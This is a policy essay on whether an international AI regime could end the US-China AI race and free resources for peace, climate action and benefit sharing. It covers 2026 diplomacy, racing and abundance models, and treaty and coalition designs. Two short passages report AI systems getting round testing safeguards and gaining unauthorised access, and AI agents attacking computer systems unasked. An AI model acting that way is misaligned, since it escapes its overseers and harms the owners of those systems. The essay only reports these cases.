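# An international AI regime as a route to lasting peace, climate cooperation and shared benefits from AI

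## The proposal and where diplomacy stands

An international AI regime is a set of binding rules that states agree on for advanced artificial intelligence, together with the bodies that administer the rules, check compliance and enforce them. No such regime binds the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Most arguments for one concern the danger that criminals or armies could misuse frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, or that humans could lose control of it. Some advocates also argue that an agreement would end the competition to build such systems first, and so remove a cause of war. They say the money and political attention that now go into that competition could then go to climate change and to spreading AI's gains among all countries.

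### A chain of five claims

This larger promise rests on five claims, each of which depends on the one before it.

1. Agreement: states agree on a regime, and the states with the most capable AI are among them.
2. Race: the AI race ends or slows as a result.
3. Peace: war between major powers becomes less likely.
4. Resources: money, skilled people and political attention become available for other uses.
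5. Use: those resources go to climate action and to sharing AI's gains.

Road traffic is an everyday example of a regime. It has a highway code, drivers must earn a licence, and police stop people who ignore the code. A regime also needs verification, which means checking that the parties keep the agreement, whether by inspection, data or technical means. A hygiene inspector who can enter a restaurant kitchen unannounced does this for food rules. For AI, inspectors might track compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run their systems. A signed text with duties, a responsible body and some way of checking would show that the claim about agreement had come true, but a joint statement of concern would not.

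An AI race is competition in which states or companies speed up AI development because they fear a rival getting ahead. Two bakers on the same street can fall into a similar race if each opens an hour earlier for fear of losing customers to the other, and both end up working longer for the same customers. Fear is part of the definition because companies also build AI for profit and would keep building it without a rival. Spending, the growth of compute and the time between model releases would all give some sign of whether an agreement had slowed the race. An agreement might well not slow it, since states could sign rules on testing and incident reporting while their companies kept building as fast as before.

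A slower race would not guarantee peace either. Two governments that had stopped racing on AI could still fight over an island or a shipping lane. Advocates hope for a durable peace, in which major powers neither fight nor expect to gain by fighting, and which survives shifts in power. The main obstacle is what theorists call a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides now but one of them will have reason to break it later. For example, an employer and a trainee both gain if the employer pays for an expensive course and the trainee then stays for three years. But once qualified, the trainee can earn more elsewhere, so the employer may refuse to pay. Between states, the same worry can make fighting today look safer than trusting a rival who will be stronger tomorrow, and in the bargaining theory of war it is one of the main causes of war. A regime would ease the worry only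 where AI was the source of it. The claim that a regime would bring lasting peace is also the hardest of the five to test, because wars between major powers are rare and nobody can observe why a war did not happen.

The claim about resources concerns a peace dividend, meaning resources freed for other uses when military or strategic rivalry falls. Peace could hold without producing one, because much of the money in AI comes from private investors, who might move it to the next profitable venture, and armies have other reasons to keep their budgets.

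Even a large dividend could go to tax cuts or pensions. Climate policy suffers from free riding, which means enjoying a shared good without contributing to it. A country that leaves emission cuts to others still benefits from a stable climate, and extra money does not change that incentive. Benefit sharing, the deliberate effort to spread AI's economic and social gains to countries that would otherwise receive less, also needs its own political decision.

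The full promise depends on all five claims holding, so a reader can be fairly confident in each claim and still have little confidence in the whole. If each claim has a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 17% (0.7^5). At 90% each, it is about 59%. These figures are illustrative, and they apply only to the full promise. A regime that only slowed the race might still prevent a disaster, and some of the later outcomes do not depend on the earlier ones. For example, rich countries could share AI's gains without a treaty on how companies develop it.

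### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026 a group of governments publicly asked for something that could grow into a regime. Twenty-two leaders and ministers, from 20 countries and the European Commission, had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) by 21 September, when the Finnish president's office published it. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, heads the list, which also includes Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, Lawrence Wong of Singapore, William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa. The signatories pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

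The signatories made three demands, each of a different party:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have scientific capacity, expertise and evaluation they can trust.
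- Member states of the United Nations should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems pass certain thresholds of capability.

The demand addressed to UN members bears directly on the claim about agreement, since an institution with those powers would be the core of a regime. But the signatories asked members only to "explore" such an institution, and they took on no duty and set no date. They did not ask anyone to build AI more slowly, though they did raise the idea of convening states at capability thresholds, which would at least give governments an occasion to discuss a slowdown.

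The signatories wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They promised only to avoid making unequal access worse, which falls short of sharing the benefits. Their wish to give every region scientific capacity goes a little further. Both passages address shared benefits, but only in words. The text does not mention climate action, the other half of the claim about how AI would be used.

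Which countries have not signed the call matters more than its wording. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatories a day later and named the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. The call can hardly end a race between the United States and China when neither has joined it. Some of the others may still change their position. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. China has been building its own ties, including a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, and in July it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

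President Donald Trump responded to the general idea within a day. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua reported in *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Earlier that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and urged the leading countries to share what they learn about new dangers.

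### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have talked about AI before, with modest results. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. More than two years then passed without official AI talks. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called that decision significant.

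The next step came out of Xi's visit to Washington. Late on 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet by November, and a channel through which each side could contact the other about serious AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not imply that the talks concern only future systems far beyond human ability. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit brought no major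 breakthrough, though analysts thought the working-level contacts were worth having.

There is some reason to expect such a channel to last if its scope stays narrow. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren used as their model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They concluded that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and each side sees practical or strategic value in taking part. This is encouraging for an incident line but less so for a regime, which would have a broad scope.

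Trump rejected combining American and Chinese AI work the day after the White House announcement. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (Al Jazeera Staff, 2026) quotes his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He also said that the country would not be "putting on brakes", and he compared warnings about AI to warnings about global warming, which he has called a hoax. A government that regards climate change as a hoax is unlikely to spend even a large peace dividend on it.

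Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, was more welcoming towards the talks but no more willing to slow AI development. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he described plans to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The talks included no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews.com noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

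### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A short item on a financial news site is weak evidence for such a broad claim, so it is safer to judge the meeting by what officials described afterwards.

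Bessent gave the most definite account the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. In remarks carried by AsiaOne in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he ranked the understanding among the main achievements of the trip. It appears to reach well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Its force is harder to judge because, as Udinmwen (2026) observed more than a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how it would work. Compliance would also be hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or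 merely confirmed it.

The incident channel and the military understanding could each make an accidental war somewhat less likely. With the channel, a government could ask its rival about a strange event before reacting to it. Under the understanding, a person might catch a machine's error before a strike. Neither needs a regime or a slower race to have that effect, so any success they have will not be evidence that ending the race brings peace, which advocates of the larger proposal need to show.

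Events in the weeks around the Shenzhen meeting suggest that the AI race itself is continuing. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. The best chip that Chinese buyers may obtain under licence is still the H200, from the second tier of the American chipmaker Nvidia's range. Bessent used reasoning typical of an AI race, arguing that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between that lead and the military understanding.

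There was also no progress toward agreement on a global regime. Euronews reported in *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) that in Shenzhen Trump argued that rules would hold back innovation, while Xi wanted humans to stay in control of AI. Xi's call for human control does not commit China to inspections or to limits on what its companies build, though it sounds friendlier to a regime than Trump's position. None of the year's AI agreements would free up any resources. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

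There are four main views on what AI diplomacy should do next. Some people want one joint regime to end the AI race, possibly with a joint project, meaning a single AI development effort that several states own and govern in place of rival ones. Others would start with a coalition of willing states and attract the rest through conditionality, which means giving benefits such as chips or advanced models only to countries that keep the rules. A third group would start by sharing AI's gains through the UN and development institutions, without waiting for the great powers to settle their rivalry. A fourth group wants competition to continue because they expect the lost progress and concentrated power under a single regime to outweigh the gains in safety.

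## The case for one joint regime that ends the race

Supporters of a single regime argue that rivals in a race take risks that none of them would take alone, and that the benefits of AI may be large enough to satisfy all of them. A state that joined the regime would give up a gamble on total victory in return for a safer world and a guaranteed share of those benefits. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much danger the race adds, and on whether states care about how rich they are or only about being richer than their rivals.

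### How a race makes AI more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument about danger into a simple mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

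If no team knows how capable any team is, itself included, and all choose the same level of safety s, each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), which falls to zero once µ reaches en.

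In the model, the risk of disaster rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Suppose the widest possible gap in capability affects the race as much as dropping every precaution. Two teams with full enmity then face a 50% chance of disaster, and five face 80%. If enmity halves, the risk falls to zero for two teams but only to 60% for five. A single team has no rivals, so it would choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favoured building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects.

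The same formula is an argument against plans that would add a serious competitor, because with full enmity between teams, adding a third raises the risk from 50% to 67%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes such a plan, a partnership of "bridge powers" that would not have to depend on the two powers at the frontier of AI. It cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The members might accept the added risk to gain influence, but their project would not end the race.

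Knowing more about capabilities can make the race riskier. For two teams with full enmity and µ at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once each team learns its own capability, and stays at 67% if they also learn each other's. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, whereas one with a long lead can be careful. A regime whose inspectors revealed each side's progress without limiting it could therefore make the race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

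The model shows how sensible teams could take a risk that they all dislike, but nobody can measure µ or e, so its percentages are not forecasts. It also assumes that any team can be safe if it chooses, but a joint project that did not know how to control its AI could cause a disaster even if it had no rivals. Some of the teams that matter are companies, so a deal between the United States and China would reduce the number of teams only if it also bound the laboratories inside each country.

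### Why abundance might make sharing beat fighting

Rivals could become less hostile if the wealth to be shared grew large enough. The technology theorist Eric Drexler has argued this since his 2018 London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The name comes from the economic term "Pareto improvement", a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Suppose two parties each hold half a unit of wealth. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other drops from 0.5 to 0.15 units and has good reason to fight. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90%, the other still gets 100 units, 200 times what it had.

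Drexler's argument also assumes that each extra unit of wealth matters less than the one before. In his model, value rises with the logarithm of wealth, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. For example, two states could split a total equally, or they could fight, with the loser keeping 1 unit and the winner taking the rest. Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, fighting is the better choice only if the chance of winning times the logarithm of the winner's wealth exceeds the logarithm of an equal share. With 4 units in total, that chance must be above ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or about 63%.

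| Total wealth | Certain equal share | Winner's wealth after a fight | Chance of winning needed, if value is logarithmic | Chance of winning needed, if every unit counts the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 63% | 50% |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 85% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 999 | 90% | 50% |

The last column shows that abundance alone does not discourage fighting. If every unit counted the same, a state with a 51% chance of winning would fight over 1,000 units as readily as over 4. With logarithmic value, taking 90% of the total instead of half is worth the same small amount at any level of wealth (ln 1.8, or about 0.59), while a loser left with 1 unit misses out on more as the total grows. The result therefore depends on how badly the loser does. If the loser kept 1% of the total instead of a fixed unit, the chance of winning needed to justify fighting would be 85% at every level of wealth,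 and growth would not discourage fighting.

Other changes to the example help Drexler's case. In the table, fighting destroys nothing. If it destroyed half of the 100 units, the winner would have 49, and even certain victory would be worse than an equal share. In a later essay, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler suggested that the logarithm understates how quickly extra wealth loses its value, because most people would be much more eager to double their present income than to double a life-changing windfall.

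The argument from abundance is weak where it assumes that a state is certain to receive its share. A rival that promises half today may later be strong enough to keep everything, which is the commitment problem again. If a state sees only an 80% chance that its rival will keep the promise, and expects to be left with 1 unit otherwise, the chance of winning it needs for racing to be worthwhile in the 100-unit case drops from 85% to about 68%. The argument therefore needs somebody to enforce the shares, and advocates of a regime want the regime to do so.

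Drexler did not expect governments to accept any of this soon. In his 2018 talk, he said thousandfold growth could not be raised in serious policy discussions at the time, and he recommended preparing draft agreements in unofficial talks for when AI forced leaders to think again. He also said such growth could help the climate. Very cheap solar power, for example, could reduce the environmental damage from energy and run machines that capture carbon from the air.

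### States that want power more than wealth

The main objection is that governments may care more about how far ahead of a rival they are than about how much they have. A government that valued only its share of the total would fight whenever it thought its chances were better than even, however much there was to share, as the last column of the table shows. In the racing model, its enmity would stay near 1. In September, Trump refused to combine American and Chinese work on the grounds that a leader does not open up to others. His reasoning is closer to this view than to Drexler's.

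A state need not be greedy to think this way. David Wood made a similar point about the future owners of advanced AI in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), on the blog dw2. Even if there were plenty for all of them, each could reasonably fear an attack by another, especially if the next advance seemed likely to give one of them a brief advantage. Wood expected this to cause instability and a risk of first strikes. The fear would be greater if an early lead could last. The research organisation RAND describes two schools of thought on this. In one, rivals invest and imitate until the lead wears away. In the other, advanced AI could let the leader entrench its position permanently. If so, a state that comes second may never get another chance, and even a rich country could sensibly refuse to take that risk.

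Drexler accepts much of this. In the later essay, Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of two years of Drexler's writing, says that "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." Drexler replies that one country's wealth threatens another only if the owner can use it to attack. AI could help states build defences quickly and on a huge scale, until attacking became pointless. They could also agree on forms of inspection that would reveal a threat without exposing every secret. Until then, uncertainty should discourage gambling because, as Drexler argued in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, no competitor can confidently predict how fast AI will advance, what weapons a rival will develop or how a war with AI on both sides would end.

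The point about uncertainty is strongest against a state that values wealth, because few governments could honestly claim an 85% chance of winning, but weaker against one that cares only about its share, which needs just over 50%. The point about defence would work against both, but only if defensive technology outpaces offensive technology, which Drexler says is possible but hasn't shown to be likely. The argument still supports putting inspections and credible defences first, with abundance making them easier to agree on.

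### Designs that stop frontier development first

The idea of putting a dangerous technology under common control dates back at least to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for atomic energy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of draft agreements for AI, found that they have multiplied since 2023. Some would halt the most advanced work until it is safe, while others would move it into a shared project.

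*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a full treaty for a halt. The treaty measures AI systems by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train them.

- Above 10^24 FLOP, states would ban development, possession and use, for civilian and military purposes alike.
- Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security.
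- Whatever the amount of computing, states would ban human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains.

States would have to report where their large concentrations of advanced chips are, thoroughly enough to help uncover secret sites. They would also test emergency plans for stopping a training run. Because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, the parties would meet at least once a year to review the ceiling. By common estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 was already above it when Miotti wrote, so the treaty would have required states to withdraw products already in use as well as prevent new ones.

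The articles closest to the larger promise are also the vaguest. Article VII commits states to work in good faith towards "effective measures" for distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, without naming an amount, a fund or a deadline. Article IX commits them to negotiate in good faith on ending an AI arms race. Miotti drew on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers made a similar promise about their own arms race. The ban itself would do more than Article IX to stop a race, if the right countries joined. But the treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it. A member could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

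The halt could be temporary. Under Article VI, states would negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the rules and research how to control very powerful AI. The agency could lift the ceiling once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy such AI safely, so the treaty could eventually lead to something like a joint project.

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) turns a similar idea into a three-phase plan for safety, stability and then flourishing. In the first phase, individual countries pass laws and set up institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international bodies keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states or a rogue developer. In the third, scientists learn to measure and engineer intelligence well enough to build transformative AI under human control. Under the main safety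 measures, as Wood summarises them on dw2, states would prohibit AI that can break out of its environment or improve other AI at machine speed, allow a system into use only with a valid safety justification, and require licences for training, computing power and applications.

The order makes sense if superintelligence could kill everyone, but countries would have to accept limits long before the largest rewards arrive. Wood, who prefers a pause to a single project, proposes sharing benefits in the meantime. Countries that gave up some of their AI ambitions would be guaranteed a share of what safer, more limited systems produced. Wood thinks such systems could deliver the main economic and humanitarian gains. Wood also thinks no agreement would work without both the United States and China.

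Later drafts keep the halt and put more emphasis on verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses how governments should respond even if the risk of extinction were "only" 10%. According to the preamble of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the treaty's stability depends on the ability to verify that every party complies. A long pause may still fail as chips and methods improve and more groups become able to build dangerous systems. This is the main argument for letting one carefully supervised body build them first.

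### Forethought's joint project

The most detailed recent design for such a body is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. It describes a US-led coalition and includes a draft treaty in plain English. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The design is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

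Nine countries would found the project. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with one another, and the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to making chips. Other countries and very large companies could buy in later. China would be invited to join, but not as a founder, on the assumption that Washington would refuse to have it as one. Taiwan would not be a founder either, despite its importance to chipmaking, because leaving it out makes Chinese membership more likely.

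The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that keep the rules, whether or not they join, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to ownership, so the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, including which company builds the AI, what limits apply to its values, and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that a real say over a few decisions can give other countries most of the benefits of an international project.

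That influence may be smaller than it looks. Companies can buy only non-voting shares. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes, enough to pass the two-thirds test alone. The six-founder requirement would then be the only voting check on the United States, and the draft treaty in the appendix omits it.

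The design also includes physical checks. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of an encrypted copy of the model, and unlocking it would require at least two-thirds of them. In notes to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. Under a milder option, each founder would own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

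Members could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP outside the project only if the project approved and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than Miotti's. Countries outside the project that respected the limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". They would receive part of the profits, access to some models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

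These benefits are partly meant to keep the peace. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), Forethought warns that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, and that countries afraid of this might steal the model or attack the data centres. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, credible American promises to share benefits and respect sovereignty could give other countries less reason to race. But such promises face the same commitment problem as Drexler's equal shares. The switches and the divided model give the founders some protection if a promise is broken, but countries outside the project would have only the promise itself to rely on.

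The project would end competition among its members without slowing AI down. Forethought wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and accepts that AGI would then come sooner. But the project would have a lead long enough to pause for months at dangerous moments. This fits the racing model, in which a leader far ahead can take more safety precautions, but only while the lead lasts. If China stayed outside, it would have a strong reason to close the gap. Forethought lists racing or conflict with China among the drawbacks of its design compared with a UN-led project.

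American leaders would have reasons to join, including shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or to start a rival project. Forethought thinks these threats would be most believable if governments expected AI to improve itself explosively, but that American leaders are more likely to see AI as closer to electricity or the internet. Sharing costs would then be the main reason to join. In the newsletter notes, the design's author is also more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable, having come to think that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone may be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

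## The case for a coalition that offers benefits to those who join

A coalition could begin without China and without a shared AI laboratory. Its supporters want the countries that control the supply of advanced chips to agree on safety rules and leave companies to build the AI. Those countries would then offer chips, models and money to other countries that accept the rules, and withhold them from countries that refuse. Forethought's project would also reward outsiders for good behaviour, but a coalition relies on such rewards much more because it has no joint project that could merge its competitors.

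### Chips for Peace

The best-known design is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments:

- **Safety regulation.** Each member would hold frontier AI at home to common standards, aimed only at catastrophic risks. Models without dangerous capabilities would be left to national law.
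- **Benefit sharing.** The countries that gain most from frontier AI would pay for programmes that spread the gains, especially to members in the Global South.
- **Nonproliferation.** Members would keep high-risk AI away from non-members, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing and by guarding model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model.

Sharing benefits compensates members for the cost of regulation, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting that regulation. Exclusion is a serious threat because, by O'Keefe's count, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

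O'Keefe doubts that states would trust an international body to regulate their companies directly. Members would write the common standards into their own laws, and the coalition would check their compliance through inspections, reviews by other members and its most powerful members' intelligence services. O'Keefe concedes that this works best if private companies build the AI and governments regulate them in good faith. The United States would be the hardest member to hold to the standards, because a coalition that depends on American chips could hardly expel it.

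Benefits also have to be generous without strengthening a country that later leaves. O'Keefe warns that a recipient could break the agreement and keep the chips or weights it had received. Providing access over the internet avoids this because the provider can switch it off, but that also means the recipient cannot fully rely on it. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreigners' access to two new Anthropic models, then lifted the restriction less than three weeks later, as Chatham House described in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An earlier attempt at graded membership was also short-lived. In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups with different access to advanced chips. A week before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration had signalled that it would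 repeal it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

### Amodei's "entente"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more openly strategic version in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain an advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly" and blocking its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority (the stick) and offer AI's benefits to a growing group of supporters (the carrot). Eventually even its worst adversaries would do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

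Amodei restated the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, arguing that the coalition should make membership as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying outside clear. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. Members would share chips freely, coordinate safety rules and defend one another with AI. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. O'Keefe had left open whether only democracies could join. Amodei's condition would allow non-democratic governments to join if they met it, but the Chinese government would have to change how it rules as well as how it develops AI.

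By September Amodei had changed his mind about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for developers to slow down how fast they improve their models, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He hoped to gain perhaps a year or two for safety research.

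The plan depends on how far ahead the democracies are. Amodei argues that they can slow down only by the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He therefore treats chip controls as a way to gain time for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and urged Washington to seek safety coordination with China while keeping the controls. He also thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

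That advantage is clearer in chips than in models. In a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei said China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity. But Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that some Chinese models are already as capable as American ones by some measures, and often cheaper. If the gap between models is small, democracies have little lead time to use now, and the chip controls would first have to widen the gap.

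### When a state would accept the offer

A state has reason to join when the benefits on offer, plus the security it gains, exceed what it could get outside. Economists call this a participation condition. It can be written as

pB + S > O

where B is the value of the benefits after the cost of obeying the rules, p is the chance that the coalition delivers them, S is the change in the state's security, and O is the value of its best alternative. S can be negative if joining leaves the state more exposed.

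Suppose the coalition offers a middle power with no frontier developer benefits worth 30 units and protection worth 10, while outside it the country could get 15 from older or freely available models. The country gives up little by joining, so it would accept even if it thought it had only a 20% chance of receiving the benefits.

Suppose the coalition makes the same offer to a rival with its own frontier developer. If the rival stays out, it has a 30% chance of winning the race, worth 100 units, and a 70% chance of coming second, worth 20, for an average of 44. It would refuse the offer, which is worth 40 even if it trusts the coalition completely. If giving up its programme also left it at the coalition's mercy, S might be −20 and the offer would be worth only 10.

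| State (illustrative figures, with p = 1) | Benefits | Security | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle power with weak alternatives | 30 | +10 | 40 | 15 | Yes |
| Middle power with a good Chinese offer | 30 | +10 | 40 | 35 | Yes, narrowly |
| Rival that trusts the coalition | 30 | +10 | 40 | 44 | No |
| Rival that fears the coalition | 30 | −20 | 10 | 44 | No |
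| Trusting rival, under tight chip controls | 30 | +10 | 40 | 24 | Yes |
| Fearful rival, under tight chip controls | 30 | −20 | 10 | 24 | No |

The chip controls in the last two rows cut the rival's chance of winning from 30% to 5%. That is enough to persuade a rival to join if it trusts the coalition, but not if it fears the coalition, and the controls are likely to increase that fear. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Chinese researchers quoted in the state-run Global Times objected that Amodei wanted both cooperation and containment. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. That gives Amodei a commercial interest in the controls,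 though it does not show that he is wrong about them.

Middle powers are easier to win over but not certain to join. If China's offer were worth 35 units, the country in the second row would need to be more than 83% sure of receiving the coalition's benefits, and Washington's reversals on access make that confidence hard to have. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to support useful AI applications for its partners, partly so that they would want less frontier computing power of their own. That would make the alternative to joining less tempting.

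Some evidence suggests that such offers attract countries that are not frontier rivals. Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) presents this as a diplomatic breakthrough, but two countries can each want American technology without resolving any of their disputes with each other.

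### Sharing benefits and sharing power

*Sharing the AI Windfall* describes how the United States might use AI's benefits as a bargaining tool, both to persuade states to join a coalition like O'Keefe's and to protect the American lead, so that the leading project can slow down for safety work without being overtaken. For example, Washington could give a competitor AI that is useful mainly for defence in return for a promise to stop certain dangerous projects and not to steal model weights. It could also offer Taiwan protection and money to secure the supply of chips. The essay's precedent is the Marshall Plan, through which American aid rebuilt Western Europe after the Second World War and strengthened alliances.

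The essay also distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Money, medicines or monitored access to a model can make a country richer without much changing its strength relative to the giver. A country gains relative power when it gets a say over how the most advanced models are developed and used, or receives technology that greatly strengthens its defences. The two kinds of sharing overlap, because a large enough payment also becomes a source of power if the giver can never take it back.

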